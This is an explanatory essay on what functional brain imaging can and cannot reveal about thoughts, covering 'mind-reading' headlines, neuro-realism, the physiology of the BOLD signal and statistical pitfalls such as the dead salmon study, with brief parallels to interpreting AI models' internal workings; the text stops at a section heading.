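# The claim that brain scans give direct access to thoughts, and its bearing on pictures of AI models' workings

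## The claim that a brain scan shows a thought

Functional brain imaging methods record activity in a living brain while a person looks, listens, remembers or decides. Researchers use them to relate brain activity to mental activity. Most people see the results as pictures, such as a grey brain with patches of red and yellow or, more recently, a computer-made image that resembles something the person in the scanner was looking at. Imaging researchers and their critics have argued for about two decades over how far it is justified to treat such a picture as the thought or perception itself. A similar argument has begun over AI models, whose developers publish diagrams and texts as accounts of how a model reaches its answers.

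### "Mind reading" in the autumn of 2026

In September and October 2026, news outlets in several countries reported on Brain-IT, a system from the Weizmann Institute of Science in Israel that recreates pictures from scans of people who were looking at them. The headlines claimed much more than that. The Jewish Chronicle ran *AI system that can ‘read your mind’ developed in Israel* (Jeffay, 2026). The Swiss site watson described the pictures as coming "directly" from the brain in *«Sehr beeindruckend»: KI rekonstruiert Bilder direkt aus dem Gehirn* (Diemer, 2026). In India, Mathrubhumi (2026) announced a mind-reading program of astonishing speed and accuracy in a Malayalam headline, and its English page title described the images as coming "from Thoughts". On the link-sharing site Drudge Retort, the user Corky (2026) reposted a more guarded headline from *MIT Technology Review* in *An AI 'Mind-Reading'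 Tool*. *MIT Technology Review* put "mind-reading" in quotation marks and described the tool as reconstructing only what a person is looking at, though the line beneath the headline mentioned scientists' hopes of doing the same for inner thoughts, mental images and even dreams.

Live Science's *This AI finds patterns in visual brain activity*, on the same kind of work, has a plainer headline. It ends with the AI turning those patterns into pictures, which is close to what happens. The people in the Weizmann study were looking at photographs, so "thoughts" is the wrong word for what the system recovered, and "directly" leaves out the AI that recovered it. Jeffay adds, well below the headline, that nobody has shown Brain-IT reconstructing dreams or arbitrary thoughts.

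The stronger language comes partly from the scientists and their institution. Jeffay quotes the Weizmann Institute's description of Brain-IT as a "'mind-reading' AI model". The scientists behind it, Beliy, Zalcher and colleagues (2025), open the abstract of *Brain-IT* by calling this kind of reconstruction "a non-invasive window into the human brain", which suggests that one can simply look in.

### Three strengths of the claim

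The neuro-optimist claim is that brain imaging gives immediate access to thoughts and perceptions. "Neuro-optimist" names a position that a journalist, lawyer or scientist may take in a single sentence without belonging to any school. People who sound like neuro-optimists may mean quite different things, so it helps to separate strong, middle and weak forms of the claim.

In its strong form, the claim is that a brain scan shows the thought, so a competent viewer could tell from the scan what the person had in mind. According to Scientific American's *A Brain Scanner Combined with an AI Language Model*, neuroscientists cannot look at a brain scan and know what someone was seeing, hearing or thinking. Researchers can tell from brain activity which areas a person is using, but not what the person is thinking, seeing or feeling, according to the magazine's *AI Can Re-create What You See from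 a Brain Scan*.

The middle form of the claim is that a trained model can infer some content from the scan data. Researchers scan a person who is looking at known pictures or listening to known words, fit a model to the pairs of scan and stimulus, and then test it on a new scan. If the model's output matches the new stimulus better than chance, the scan must have held information about that stimulus. How much content a model can infer is an empirical question, and the answer has changed over time. In 2014, *Empirical neuroenchantment* stated that the best techniques could decode basic perceptual information but not complex thoughts. Work on decoding language has since challenged that limit. Princeton University's *Reading Minds (Almost)* still limits the result of its own picture-reconstruction study to visual perception, as opposed to arbitrary thoughts or memories.

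The weak form of the claim is only that imaging data are evidence about which mental processes occur, not that they reveal the content of a thought. Suppose the signal from one spot in the brain rises whenever a volunteer sees a fearful face and falls whenever the face is neutral. That is some reason to think neurons there respond to emotional expression, and a researcher can weigh it together with evidence from behaviour, brain injuries and other experiments.

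Critics mostly target the strong form. In *The Limits of Neuro-Talk*, Crawford (2008) wanted to separate "the science from the scientism" in fields such as neurolaw and neuromarketing, where he saw cultural entrepreneurs borrowing the authority of neuroscience. His complaint doesn't apply to much of the laboratory work. Most imaging researchers defend the middle or the weak form. Aguirre's long essay *Functional neuroimaging* is mostly about what scans cannot establish, but it still rejects the comparison with phrenology, the old practice of reading character from the shape of the skull. In his view, the field has moved from explaining the mind towards predicting mental states, which brings it to "the brink of science fiction" by offering access to the private mental states of people who choose to cooperate.

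The two sides can therefore both be right. A trained model can work out from a household's electricity readings that somebody is cooking, even though the readings do not show the cooking itself. In the same way, a decoder can succeed even if the brain scan does not display a thought.

In the *MIT Technology Review* article that Corky quotes, the neuroscientist Tommy Sprague calls it worrying that someone might secretly extract information about a person's thinking. An fMRI scanner is poorly suited to this because it needs the cooperation Aguirre describes. The measurements often take an hour or more, during which the person must keep still and attend to the task, and Aguirre points out that an unwilling subject could spoil them just by looking away.

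### Two kinds of black box

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs an observer can record but whose inner workings are hidden. Other people's minds are the oldest example. We observe what happens to a person and what the person then says and does, and we guess the rest. Much of the appeal of brain imaging comes from the impression that it reveals these hidden workings.

A brain scan shows a thought only in part, and better scanners would still not show it completely. Aguirre distinguishes the practical limits of present methods from logical limits that would remain even with "omniscient imaging", an imaginary technique that would continuously measure the biochemical state of every cell in the nervous system at once. He considers the practical limits minor compared with the logical ones. A complete record of the cells would still not show which of the recorded events make up a given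 thought and which merely accompany it.

Something like omniscient imaging exists for AI models. A neural network consists of parameters, which are numbers fixed by training, and it computes further numbers, called activations, as it turns an input into an output. An investigator who has the model can read all of these numbers exactly, run the same input again, change a single number and see what happens. People still call such a model a black box, because the billions of numbers come without an explanation of what they mean. "Black box" can therefore mean that we don't know what is going on inside, or that we don't know how to interpret it. Brain researchers face both problems. Investigators with full access to an AI model face almost only the second, while outsiders studying a company's closed model may face both.

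Irani (2024), who heads the Brain-IT team, asked in the lecture *Reading Minds & Machines-AND-The Wisdom of a Crowd of Brains* whether one can reconstruct the images a person saw directly from fMRI recordings, and whether one can reconstruct a network's training data directly from its parameters. She answered "Yes!" to both. The parallel is real, but it concerns what went into each system. Recovering these inputs does not reveal what the person made of a photograph or how the network reasons from its training examples.

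### What the main methods record

Four methods produce most of the evidence about activity in healthy human brains, and they differ in what they pick up and how finely.

Electroencephalography (EEG), which Hans Berger developed in the 1920s, uses electrodes on the scalp to record voltage changes that arise as charged particles cross the membranes of neurons. It tracks these changes millisecond by millisecond. The skull and scalp distort the electrical field, so EEG shows only roughly where the activity took place.

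Magnetoencephalography (MEG) records the faint magnetic fields that the same currents produce. It is as fast as EEG. Aguirre classes its spatial resolution as coarse too, although bone distorts magnetic fields less than electrical ones.

In positron emission tomography (PET), the subject receives a radioactively labelled compound, often a modified glucose, by injection or inhalation. Active neurons take up more of the glucose, and detectors around the head register where the radiation comes from. PET locates activity better than EEG does, but it lags behind events and exposes the subject to ionising radiation.

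Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygenation, which follow changes in neural activity after a delay. Researchers call this measurement the blood-oxygenation-level-dependent (BOLD) signal. The scanner covers the whole brain every one to three seconds and records one value for each voxel, a block of brain volume usually between half a millimetre and three millimetres a side. In an essay for Nautilus, a former fMRI researcher notes that one voxel can contain more than 500,000 neurons, and compares interpreting its signal to finding the average opinion on foreign policy among that many people while they all argue at once.

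fMRI has become the dominant method because it uses no ionizing radiation and offers a workable balance between precision in timing and in location. Nearly all the disputed images come from it.

### Neuro-realism and the readable mind

A brain image can also persuade people of something without revealing the content of a thought. *fMRI in the Public Eye* (2005), by Eric Racine, Ofek Bar-Ilan and Judy Illes, examined press coverage of fMRI. It describes a habit of treating brain images as visual proof that a subjective experience, such as love, pain or addiction, is real. Racine coined the word neuro-realism for this. MindBlog (2007) repeats one of the paper's examples, a Boston Globe article about high-fat foods activating reward centres in the brain, with a headline to the effect that fat really does bring pleasure. This was not in doubt, and the volunteers could have confirmed it without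 a scan.

Racine and his colleagues identified two further habits in the coverage. Neuro-essentialism is writing about the brain as though it were the person, the self or the soul, and neuro-policy is using brain research to back a political agenda. They studied only reporting on brain technologies, so their work doesn't show how common any of these habits are in reporting on the brain more generally.

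Neuro-realism is mistaken because every experience presumably has some counterpart in the brain. Finding that counterpart can help explain where or how the experience arises, but it is very little evidence that the experience is genuine. The exception is people who cannot report their experiences, such as the patients with severe brain injuries whom Jeffay mentions. Doctors might one day assess these patients' awareness with systems like Brain-IT. A scan could then help show whether they are having an experience, which the volunteers eating fat could report themselves.

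The word has a second meaning, which is easy to confuse with Racine's. In *Beyond the Neuro-realism Fallacy*, Casini uses it to mean believing that scans are visual evidence of brain activity while ignoring the work of acquiring the data and making the image. This use follows the anthropologist Joseph Dumit. Racine's meaning instead concerns readers who give scans too much weight as proof about the mind.

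In *Reading the Human Brain* (2016), the sociologist Nikolas Rose examines how people came to think of the mind as something that can be read. On his account, medicine made the body legible long ago, and the mind followed when new imaging technologies allowed researchers to argue that particular mental states, and even particular thoughts, have characteristic patterns of brain activation. The technology spread while philosophers were still debating how mind and brain relate. Rose pays special attention to the settings where people welcomed the idea: lie detection, security screening, and the assessment of patients in a persistent vegetative state. In each setting, somebody with authority wants to know what is in a person's mind and cannot get, or will not trust, the person's own word. Rose's account does not depend on the scans working well, since its subject is how the mind came to count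 as material, knowable and transparent.

The market has behaved much as one would expect from Rose's account. The Nautilus essay describes companies trying to bring fMRI into court as evidence on truth-telling, insanity and injury. It also cites a 2019 Wall Street Journal article in which the entrepreneur Jerry Kaplan speculated that people might someday learn, with some precision, whether a spouse really loves them.

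### From signal to reconstruction

How much a brain image can support depends on its inferential distance, the number of assumptions and steps of reasoning between the image and what someone takes it to show. fMRI first records blood oxygenation, which lags neural activity by seconds. Researchers then test whether the signal in each voxel rises and falls with the experiment. The colours on the resulting statistical map represent test statistics, not amounts of neural activity.

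Next, someone turns the map into a picture. The physicist John Mallard, whose team in Aberdeen built the first whole-body MRI scanner, insisted that imaging "is an array of measurements". Casini recounts that the team's 1974 image of a dead mouse began as a printed grid of numbers. The researchers chose the colours, painted it by hand and added the animal's outline by artistic licence. The picture still showed swelling where the mouse's neck had been broken. Software now colours functional scans, but people still choose the colours and the cut-off below which nothing appears. A researcher or reader then interprets the picture by naming the mental process that a coloured patch is supposed to indicate.

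A decoder is a model trained to predict a stimulus, label or description from brain activity. Its input is the voxel values, not the coloured brain images shown in newspapers. Reconstruction goes further and produces a new image or text meant to resemble what the person saw, heard or imagined. The surfer and the giraffe in the Brain-IT coverage are reconstructions. An image generator drew them, guided by the scan, and used its training to fill in details the scan didn't determine.

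## What the scanner measures

The BOLD signal is informative only because blood responds to the activity of nearby neurons. Physiologists call this link neurovascular coupling, and every fMRI finding about the mind depends on it.

### From firing neurons to a number

A neuron signals by letting charged particles flow across its membrane, and it must then use energy to pump them back. Recycling the chemicals that carry signals between cells also uses energy. So when the neurons in a region become more active, they take up more oxygen from the blood.

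One might expect the blood there to run short of oxygen, and sometimes it does for a moment. The small arteries nearby then widen and let in more fresh blood than the tissue needs. Peter Fox and Marcus Raichle measured this surplus with PET in 1986. According to slides from NIMH (2016), the US National Institute of Mental Health, the fraction of the available oxygen that the tissue extracted fell by 19% during stimulation. A relation named Fick's principle shows how this can happen:

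oxygen use = blood flow × oxygen content of arterial blood × fraction extracted

The oxygen content of arterial blood barely changes during a task. If blood flow to a region rises by 30% and oxygen use by 5%, the fraction of oxygen extracted from the blood falls by about 19% (1.05 ÷ 1.30 ≈ 0.81). The blood leaving the region therefore carries more oxygen than it did at rest, even though the tissue is consuming more.

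The scanner can detect changes in blood oxygen because haemoglobin, the iron-rich protein that carries oxygen in the blood, has different magnetic properties without it. Deoxygenated haemoglobin is paramagnetic and disturbs the magnetic field around it, as The Scientist's *Demystifying BOLD fMRI Data* explains. During a scan, a radio pulse sets hydrogen nuclei, most of them in water, spinning in step. They give off a signal that fades over some tens of milliseconds as they drift out of step, and they drift faster near deoxygenated haemoglobin. The scanner typically reads the signal about 30 milliseconds after the pulse, so a voxel with less deoxygenated haemoglobin produces a larger number.

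The number an fMRI scanner records for each voxel has no meaningful unit, so researchers can only compare it with the number from the same voxel at another time. The difference is often about half a percent. An "active" region is one where the signal was higher during one task than during another task or rest, but other regions were working too.

### Electrodes inside the scanner

The main reason to trust the BOLD signal is an experiment that recorded neurons and blood at the same time. In *Neurophysiological investigation of the basis of the fMRI signal* (2001), Logothetis, Pauls and colleagues used electrodes to record from the visual cortex of ten anaesthetised monkeys while they lay in a scanner. The scanner's rapidly changing magnetic fields induce currents in any nearby wire, so the team had to build its own electrodes and circuits to cancel the interference. The monkeys saw rotating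 chequerboards, usually for between 4 and 24 seconds, and the scanner took an image every quarter of a second.

The electrodes picked up two kinds of neural signal. Multi-unit activity is the firing of neurons within a few tenths of a millimetre of the electrode tip, and is roughly the region's output. Local field potentials are slower voltage changes from up to a few millimetres away, and mostly reflect the neurons' input and local processing.

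BOLD rose with neural activity, and it rose further when the chequerboard had more contrast. The team then tried to predict the BOLD curve from the electrode recordings. Field potentials accounted for 52% of its variance on average and multi-unit activity for 45%. In one good session the figures were about 91% and 73%.

At about a quarter of the sites, multi-unit activity dropped back to its starting level within two to four seconds, even though the chequerboard was still turning. The field potentials and BOLD stayed high. The team never saw the reverse. The team concluded that BOLD reflects a region's input and local processing more than its output, and that fMRI may show activation where an electrode would detect no neurons firing.

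*Persistent Activity During Working Memory From Front to Back* notes that field potentials and output firing both predict BOLD well under normal conditions. Researchers needed a drug to separate the two signals. When the drug blocked the output firing, BOLD still followed the field potentials but no longer followed the firing. People often misremember this result as showing that BOLD has nothing to do with firing.

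The monkey experiment has limits as a basis for interpreting human brain scans. The animals were unconscious, the electrodes were in the visual cortex, and the analysis used only voxels whose signal already followed the chequerboard. The experiment is therefore strong evidence about BOLD increases in a region that responds to a stimulus, but much weaker evidence about decreases, or about regions involved in memory or planning. Direct recordings from human cortex are scarce, and usually come from epilepsy patients whose seizures drugs could not control (Ojemann, Ramsey and Ojemann, 2013).

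Logothetis and colleagues also found that the neural signals had a signal-to-noise ratio at least ten times higher than BOLD's. A cautious statistical cut-off will therefore miss much real activity, so a region without colour on a brain image may still have been active.

### What the delay and the voxel hide

In the monkeys, BOLD began to rise about 2.2 seconds after the neurons responded and levelled off about seven seconds later. After the stimulus ends, the signal takes about as long to fall, and it often dips below its starting level before it recovers. A glimpse of a face can therefore affect the signal for about 15 seconds. By the time the signal starts to rise, the person may have recognised the face, remembered the name and begun to say it. A faster scanner would not help much, because most of the delay is in the blood vessels.

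Researchers can partly separate overlapping blood responses to brief events, because the responses add up in a fairly regular way. Someone who knows when each event happened can estimate how much it contributed to the combined signal. Logothetis and colleagues found that a model based on adding responses worked well for short stimuli and worse for long ones, and that the shape of the blood response differed between animals and between recording sites. If the signal in one region peaks a second before the signal in another, the neurons there may have responded earlier, or the blood vessels there may react faster.

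The scan also loses spatial detail, because the single number for a voxel may represent more than half a million neurons. That number cannot show which neurons fired or in what pattern, and it might not change if some became more active while others became less active. It also cannot distinguish neurons that excite their neighbours from those that inhibit them, since both use energy. According to NIMH's slides, the signal comes primarily from veins, which drain blood from the surrounding tissue, so the strongest signal may lie a little way from the neurons responsible.

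fMRI can still show where activity changed, to within a few millimetres, and roughly when, to within a few seconds.

### Does BOLD move the same way as oxygen use?

Fick's principle also shows how BOLD could mislead by falling when neurons are working harder. BOLD depends on the balance between how much oxygen arrives and how much the tissue uses. If oxygen use rises by 10% while flow rises by only 5%, the tissue extracts a larger fraction of the oxygen, so BOLD falls.

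In December 2025, *Nature Neuroscience* published a study suggesting that such mismatches are common. Samira Epp, Valentin Riedl and colleagues scanned 40 people. In the main task, the volunteers worked out the missing number in a series. In the control task, they saw a row of letters and judged whether the first was a vowel.

Epp's group estimated oxygen use with a model that combined MRI measurements of blood flow, blood volume and deoxygenated haemoglobin. The most trusted method is PET with a radioactive oxygen tracer. In about 40% of voxels with a significant BOLD change, estimated average oxygen use had moved in the opposite direction to the BOLD signal.

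If that figure is right, a researcher who reads higher BOLD as more activity and lower BOLD as less will be wrong about two times in five. In its press release, the Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2025) anticipated brain models that show how much oxygen the tissue consumes, instead of activation maps that rely on assumptions about blood flow. The study received wide news coverage and started a debate among imaging researchers.

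### How noise can reverse a sign

The 40% figure depends on getting the direction of each change right, and a noisy estimate can easily have the wrong sign. Suppose that a task truly raises oxygen use in a voxel by 1%, and that the group average has a standard error of 4%. If researchers repeated the whole experiment many times, their averages would scatter around 1% with a standard deviation of 4%. The true effect is then a quarter of its standard error. With normally distributed noise, the chance that the average comes out below zero is

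Φ(−0.25) ≈ 0.40

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Two times in five, the researchers would report that oxygen use fell when it had risen. If they had measured BOLD precisely enough to see that it rose, they would count the voxel as a mismatch, although the two signals truly agree.

A standard error of 4% is plausible. A study with 38 participants would have one if the individual estimates had a standard deviation of about 25%. The chance of an estimate having the wrong sign falls as the true effect grows, from 31% when the effect is half the standard error to 16% when the two are equal and about 2% when the effect is twice the standard error.

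Alexander Huth, a neuroscientist at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this explanation with a simulation in 2026. He took the effect sizes from Epp's study, made the underlying BOLD and oxygen signals agree perfectly, and added a moderate amount of noise. About 40% of the simulated voxels still showed a mismatch. So noise could have produced the published figure, though a simulation cannot show that it did.

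### The reanalysis

Epp's group had made its data and code public. In *Opposing BOLD signals and oxygen metabolism largely arise from statistical uncertainty in metabolic estimates* (2026), Goltermann, Huth and Büchel reanalysed the complete data available for 38 of the participants. Huth also worked on the simulation, so the simulation and the reanalysis are not independent. When the three researchers compared group averages as Epp's group had done, they found mismatches in about 35% of voxels, close to the original result.

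They then looked at how much each measure varied between participants. In voxels with a significant BOLD change, the standard deviation of the change in oxygen use was typically 3.7 times its mean, against 1.6 times for BOLD. That comparison favours BOLD, because they had picked these voxels for their consistent BOLD response. Oxygen use was still the noisier measure across the whole cortex, though the gap was smaller, at 4.7 against 3.7.

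Goltermann and colleagues also counted how many participants had BOLD and oxygen use change in the same direction at each voxel. The average was 54%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Of 19,190 voxels, only 65 showed reliable agreement across participants and 10 showed reliable disagreement. This test is very strict, since about four in five participants had to show the same pattern for a voxel to count.

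In a more lenient test, the researchers checked only whether the group's average change in oxygen use differed reliably from zero. Where it did, they compared its direction with that of the BOLD change.

| Voxels with a significant BOLD change | Oxygen use moved the same way | Oxygen use moved the opposite way | No reliable change in oxygen use |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17.4% | 5.4% | 77.2% |
| BOLD rose | 26.0% | 0.4% | 73.6% |
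| BOLD fell | 1.7% | 14.6% | 83.7% |

For more than three quarters of the voxels, the data could not show whether BOLD and oxygen use agreed, so they do not support the claim that the two disagree in 40% of voxels.

The rows for rising and falling BOLD look very different, however. Where BOLD rose and oxygen use changed reliably, the two almost always agreed, but where BOLD fell, mismatches outnumbered matches by more than eight to one. Random noise around two signals that truly agree would leave more matches than mismatches. Either oxygen use rose in many of those voxels, or the MRI method systematically misestimates it there. Goltermann and colleagues note that earlier studies combining PET with fMRI also found mismatches where BOLD fell, which makes a purely technical explanation less likely. Epp's group may therefore have been right about many of the decreases, even though its overall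 figure was too high.

### The reviewers' reservations

The journal eLife published the reanalysis with its reviews in June 2026, before any revision. The editors called the case convincing, but both reviewers had reservations.

One reviewer objected that the paper takes absence of evidence as evidence of absence. The 77.2% may include both voxels where the measurement was too weak to detect a change in oxygen use and voxels where oxygen use truly stayed the same, and the test cannot distinguish the two. If BOLD often rose without any change in oxygen use, that would be interesting in itself but would not support the claim that the two mostly agree. The reviewer also listed other criticisms of Epp's study, including that its choice of voxels inflated the 40% figure, and cited a published comment by Chen and colleagues as one of the first contributions to the debate.

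The other reviewer pointed out that the reanalysis selected voxels with a different statistical test from the original, which might have lowered the number of mismatches. It also calculated the change in oxygen use differently. Epp's group seems to have chosen its calculation to stop errors from building up, so the new one may have added some of the uncertainty that the reanalysis reports.

This reviewer also suggested how the original measurements could be biased. The method for measuring blood volume counts all the blood in a voxel, whereas the BOLD signal comes mostly from veins and capillaries. In voxels with a lot of arterial blood, the method might overestimate the relevant volume and underestimate flow, making oxygen use appear to change in the wrong direction. Averaging over more participants would not remove this error, so measuring the same people with oxygen-tracer PET would be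 a better check.

### What a rise and a fall in BOLD are evidence for

A rise in BOLD is good evidence that neurons in or near the voxel were working harder than in the comparison condition. The monkey recordings support this directly, and the human oxygen data agree where they are clear enough to judge. But a rise is not evidence that the region sent out more signals or that excitation increased more than inhibition.

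Even to infer a rise in neural activity, researchers have to assume that the link between neurons and blood is the same in both conditions. That assumption is reasonable when a healthy person does two similar tasks a minute apart. It is riskier when researchers compare drugged people with sober ones, or alert people with drowsy ones. The Transmitter's *Psychedelics muddy fMRI results* describes an experiment in which a psychedelic altered neurovascular coupling in mice, and did so differently across brain regions. The same researchers found possible signs of this in data from a 2024 fMRI study of psilocybin. A difference between drugged and sober scans could therefore come partly from the blood vessels. Arousal is also a problem. The Transmitter's *Arousal neurons' activity explains brain's blood flow dynamics in mice* reports another study, in which the blood signal reflected more than the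 overall firing rate.

A fall in BOLD is much weaker evidence. It indicates that the voxel held more deoxygenated haemoglobin than in the comparison condition, which can happen because the neurons became less active or because blood flow did not keep up with their demand. A researcher needs another measurement, such as PET or an electrode recording, before concluding that a region became less active. This matters most for the default mode network, a group of regions where BOLD usually falls when people turn to a demanding task. Researchers have often described these regions as switching off.

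None of this weakens decoding much. A decoder needs only a signal that differs consistently between, say, faces and houses, and a fall in BOLD is as useful for that as a rise. Even if the 40% figure had held up in full, it would have undermined the labels "more active" and "less active", but a decoder could still have identified what someone was looking at.

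## From scanner data to a statistical map

An fMRI session produces a long series of images, each containing between 40,000 and 500,000 voxels, according to *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition* (Vul, Harris and colleagues, 2009). To turn these images into one map, researchers correct for head movement, align each brain to a standard one, smooth the images, fit a statistical model to every voxel, compare two conditions and hide the voxels that fall below a threshold. They can choose among reasonable settings at every step.

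Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues tested how much these choices matter in *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020). They gave the same scans to 70 research teams and asked each to analyse them as it normally would. All but one of the teams had published fMRI studies, and no two used the same procedure.

### Preparing the images

People move their heads slightly during a scan, so a given voxel may cover different tissue from one image to the next. Software treats the head as a rigid object, estimates how far it has shifted and turned, and moves each image back into line. This fixes only part of the problem, so many researchers also include the estimated movements in the statistical model or discard images taken while the person was moving. Strict rules can exclude a lot of data. In a study of 11,874 children, Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022),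 in *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, kept 9,753 under a lenient rule for movement and 3,928 under a strict one. Movement that coincides with the task is especially hard to correct. If volunteers tense their necks whenever they press a button, a lenient correction leaves movement that looks like a brain response, but a strict one also removes some of the real response.

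To combine data from several people, researchers stretch and squeeze each brain image to fit a template. Brains differ in more than shape, so the same point on the template may have different functions in two people, and a small region that responds in everyone can vanish from the group average. Alignment also involves recalculating the data on a new grid of voxels. Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017) pointed out that the spacing of this grid strongly affects the results of some common significance tests.

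Smoothing replaces each voxel's value with a weighted average of its own value and its neighbours'. This partly cancels out random noise and helps regions that don't quite line up across people overlap better, but it also blurs small regions into their surroundings. Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2015), in *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?*, list the default smoothing widths of the three most common software packages as 8 millimetres for SPM, 5 for FSL and 4 for AFNI. A researcher who keeps the default will therefore get a blurrier map from SPM than from FSL or AFNI.

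Among the 70 teams, those with smoother final maps were more likely to report a positive finding. The amount of smoothing they deliberately applied did not predict this by itself, because other steps, such as how they handled head movement, also affected how smooth the maps were.

### Fitting a model to each voxel

Most studies then apply the general linear model, which describes one voxel at a time:

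y = Xβ + ε

Here y is the list of values the scanner recorded for the voxel, one per image. Each column of the table X is a curve that the researchers expect to find in the signal. To make the column for a task, they start with a line that is 1 while the task is on and 0 while it is off, then delay and blur it to match the slow response of the blood. Other columns may describe head movement. The numbers in β are how much of each curve the signal contains, and ε is the part the curves don't explain. The software picks the β that minimizes the sum of the squared values in ε.

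Suppose that a volunteer looks at faces and houses, and that the estimates for one voxel are a rise of 0.8% for faces and 0.3% for houses. The contrast between the two conditions is the difference, 0.5%. Dividing it by its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty, gives the test statistic:

t = (β for faces − β for houses) ÷ standard error

If two voxels both show an estimated difference of 0.5%, but the standard error is 0.15% for the first and 0.25% for the second, their t values are about 3.3 and 2.0. With a typical cut-off of about 3.1, only the first would appear in colour. A bright patch can therefore mean a large effect or a precise measurement. In a group study, researchers calculate the contrast for each person and then test whether the average differs from zero.

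A mistake in the statistical model can reverse a map. In the study by Botvinik-Nezer's group, volunteers decided whether to accept gambles, and teams of analysts looked for brain activity that rose with the size of the possible gain. For two of the group's hypotheses, seven teams produced maps that were roughly the reverse of most others. Four of the seven had used a model that did not properly separate the effect of the possible gain from the brain's general response to doing the task, an error that a reader could not have spotted in the finished maps.

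### When subtraction fails

Almost any task engages most of the brain, since people need to see the stimulus and make a response. Researchers therefore subtract the brain activity in one condition from the activity in another to isolate the process they want to study. Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *From ‘blobs’ to mental states*, traces this method to the nineteenth-century physiologist Franciscus Donders, who subtracted the time people took to do a simple task from the time they took to do a more complicated one. The difference was supposed to be the duration of the extra mental step.

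Subtraction works only if adding a component to a task leaves the other components unchanged. Psychologists call this assumption pure insertion. Suppose volunteers look at words silently in one condition and read them aloud in the other, and a researcher labels the difference "speech production". People who are about to read a word aloud may also look at it more carefully. If looking raises the signal in part of the visual cortex by 0.5% in the silent condition and by 0.7% in the reading-aloud condition, the subtraction leaves 0.2%, and a visual region appears on the map of speech production.

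Researchers can check for this by adding two more conditions, one in which people speak without seeing a word and one in which they do neither. They then compare the effect of speaking when a word is on the screen with its effect when no word is shown. If the two effects differ, the components interact and a simple subtraction is misleading. Doubling the number of conditions leaves less scanning time for each.

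People resting in a scanner still daydream, plan dinner or listen to the noise, so rest is not a neutral baseline either. A task-minus-rest map shows how brain activity during the task differs from activity during daydreaming, planning or listening.

The timing of tasks can also affect the map. Early fMRI studies used block designs, borrowed from PET, in which volunteers repeat one task for perhaps half a minute before switching. Gomez-Lavin notes that people soon learn what is coming and get bored, so the contrast can reflect expectation and boredom. In the late 1990s, researchers began to use event-related designs, which mix different trials and vary the gaps between them.

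### Sixty false positives

Setting the threshold is the last step, and the one where fMRI researchers made their most visible mistakes. They usually set it by the p-value, the probability of getting a test statistic at least as large as the observed one if the voxel does not respond at all. According to *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, the usual standard in early studies was p < 0.001 at each voxel, which is 50 times stricter than the 0.05 common elsewhere in science.

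But a map involves a separate test for every voxel. With 60,000 independent voxels, roughly a human brain's worth at common settings, and no real effect anywhere, the expected number of false positives is

60,000 × 0.001 = 60

The chance of a completely blank map is 0.999 multiplied by itself 60,000 times, which is practically zero.

The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false positive in the map (the familywise error rate) at 5%, a voxel must reach p < 0.05 ÷ 60,000, or about 0.0000008.

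Controlling the false discovery rate is more lenient, because it limits the expected share of false positives among the voxels that pass. The usual procedure, by Benjamini and Hochberg, sorts the voxels by p-value and finds the largest number k for which the k-th smallest p-value is no greater than 0.05 × k ÷ 60,000. The k voxels with the smallest p-values pass. The cut-off is therefore looser when many voxels respond.

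Real activity tends to cover several neighbouring voxels, and cluster correction relies on this. A grid of 60,000 voxels has about 180,000 pairs that share a face. The chance that both voxels in a pair pass by accident is 0.001 × 0.001, so the whole map would contain, on average, 0.18 false pairs and fewer than 0.001 false connected groups of three. A researcher who ignores anything smaller than three connected voxels would almost always get a blank map, which is the right answer here.

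The methods also differ in how much real activity they miss. Suppose that 600 of the 60,000 voxels form a solid block that does respond, and that their test statistics average 4, on a scale where noise has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The expected results are:

| Method | Cut-off for each voxel | Real voxels found, out of 600 | False voxels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | p < 0.001 | 491 | 59 |
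| Bonferroni | p < 0.0000008 | 129 | 0.05 |
| False discovery rate of 5% | p < 0.0004 | 443 | 23 |
| Clusters of three or more | p < 0.001 | about 490 | fewer than 1 |

The example overstates the advantage of cluster correction by assuming independent voxels and a compact region. Neighbouring voxels in a real scan have similar values, partly because of smoothing, so false positives also form clusters. The minimum cluster size must then be much larger than three, and researchers have to calculate it from an estimate of how smooth the noise is. A significant cluster also shows only that something within it responded, not that every voxel did.

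The similarity between neighbouring voxels also makes the Bonferroni correction perform worse. *Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging* explains that the method treats every voxel as a separate test, so its threshold is far stricter than necessary and it misses real effects.

### The dead salmon

All of these corrections were available when a group of psychologists scanned a dead fish to show what happens when researchers skip them. *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, which Bennett, Baird and colleagues presented in 2009, describes the subject as a salmon about 18 inches long that "was not alive at the time of scanning". The psychologists showed it 48 photographs of people in social situations over nearly six minutes and asked it to judge what the people were feeling.

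They ran a standard analysis with 8 millimetres of smoothing and compared scans taken while the photographs were shown with scans taken at rest. At p < 0.001 and a minimum of three connected voxels, they found a cluster of 81 cubic millimetres in the salmon's brain cavity and a smaller one in its spinal column. Neither cluster remained significant when they controlled the false discovery rate or the familywise error rate at 5%, or even when they relaxed the limit to 25%.

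The salmon scan is an example of a null test, in which researchers run the whole analysis on data or a system known to lack what they are looking for. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes how AI researchers now do the same with untrained networks.

The two standard corrections gave the right answer for the fish, so the experiment does not prove that fMRI doesn't work, though people sometimes cite it that way. It was also slightly harsher than a test of multiple comparisons alone, because Bennett's team did not correct for the tendency of successive measurements to resemble each other. Ignoring this tendency can make noise look more significant than it is.

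In practice, many fMRI studies have not corrected for multiple comparisons. Bennett and colleagues reviewed the 2008 volumes of several journals and found that 74% of the relevant studies in *NeuroImage* had made the correction, but only 60% in *Social Cognitive and Affective Neuroscience*. At one conference poster session, they found that only 9 out of 42 had. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* later found that 41% of 241 studies published between 2007 and 2012 reported no formal correction.

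### Null tests on resting brains

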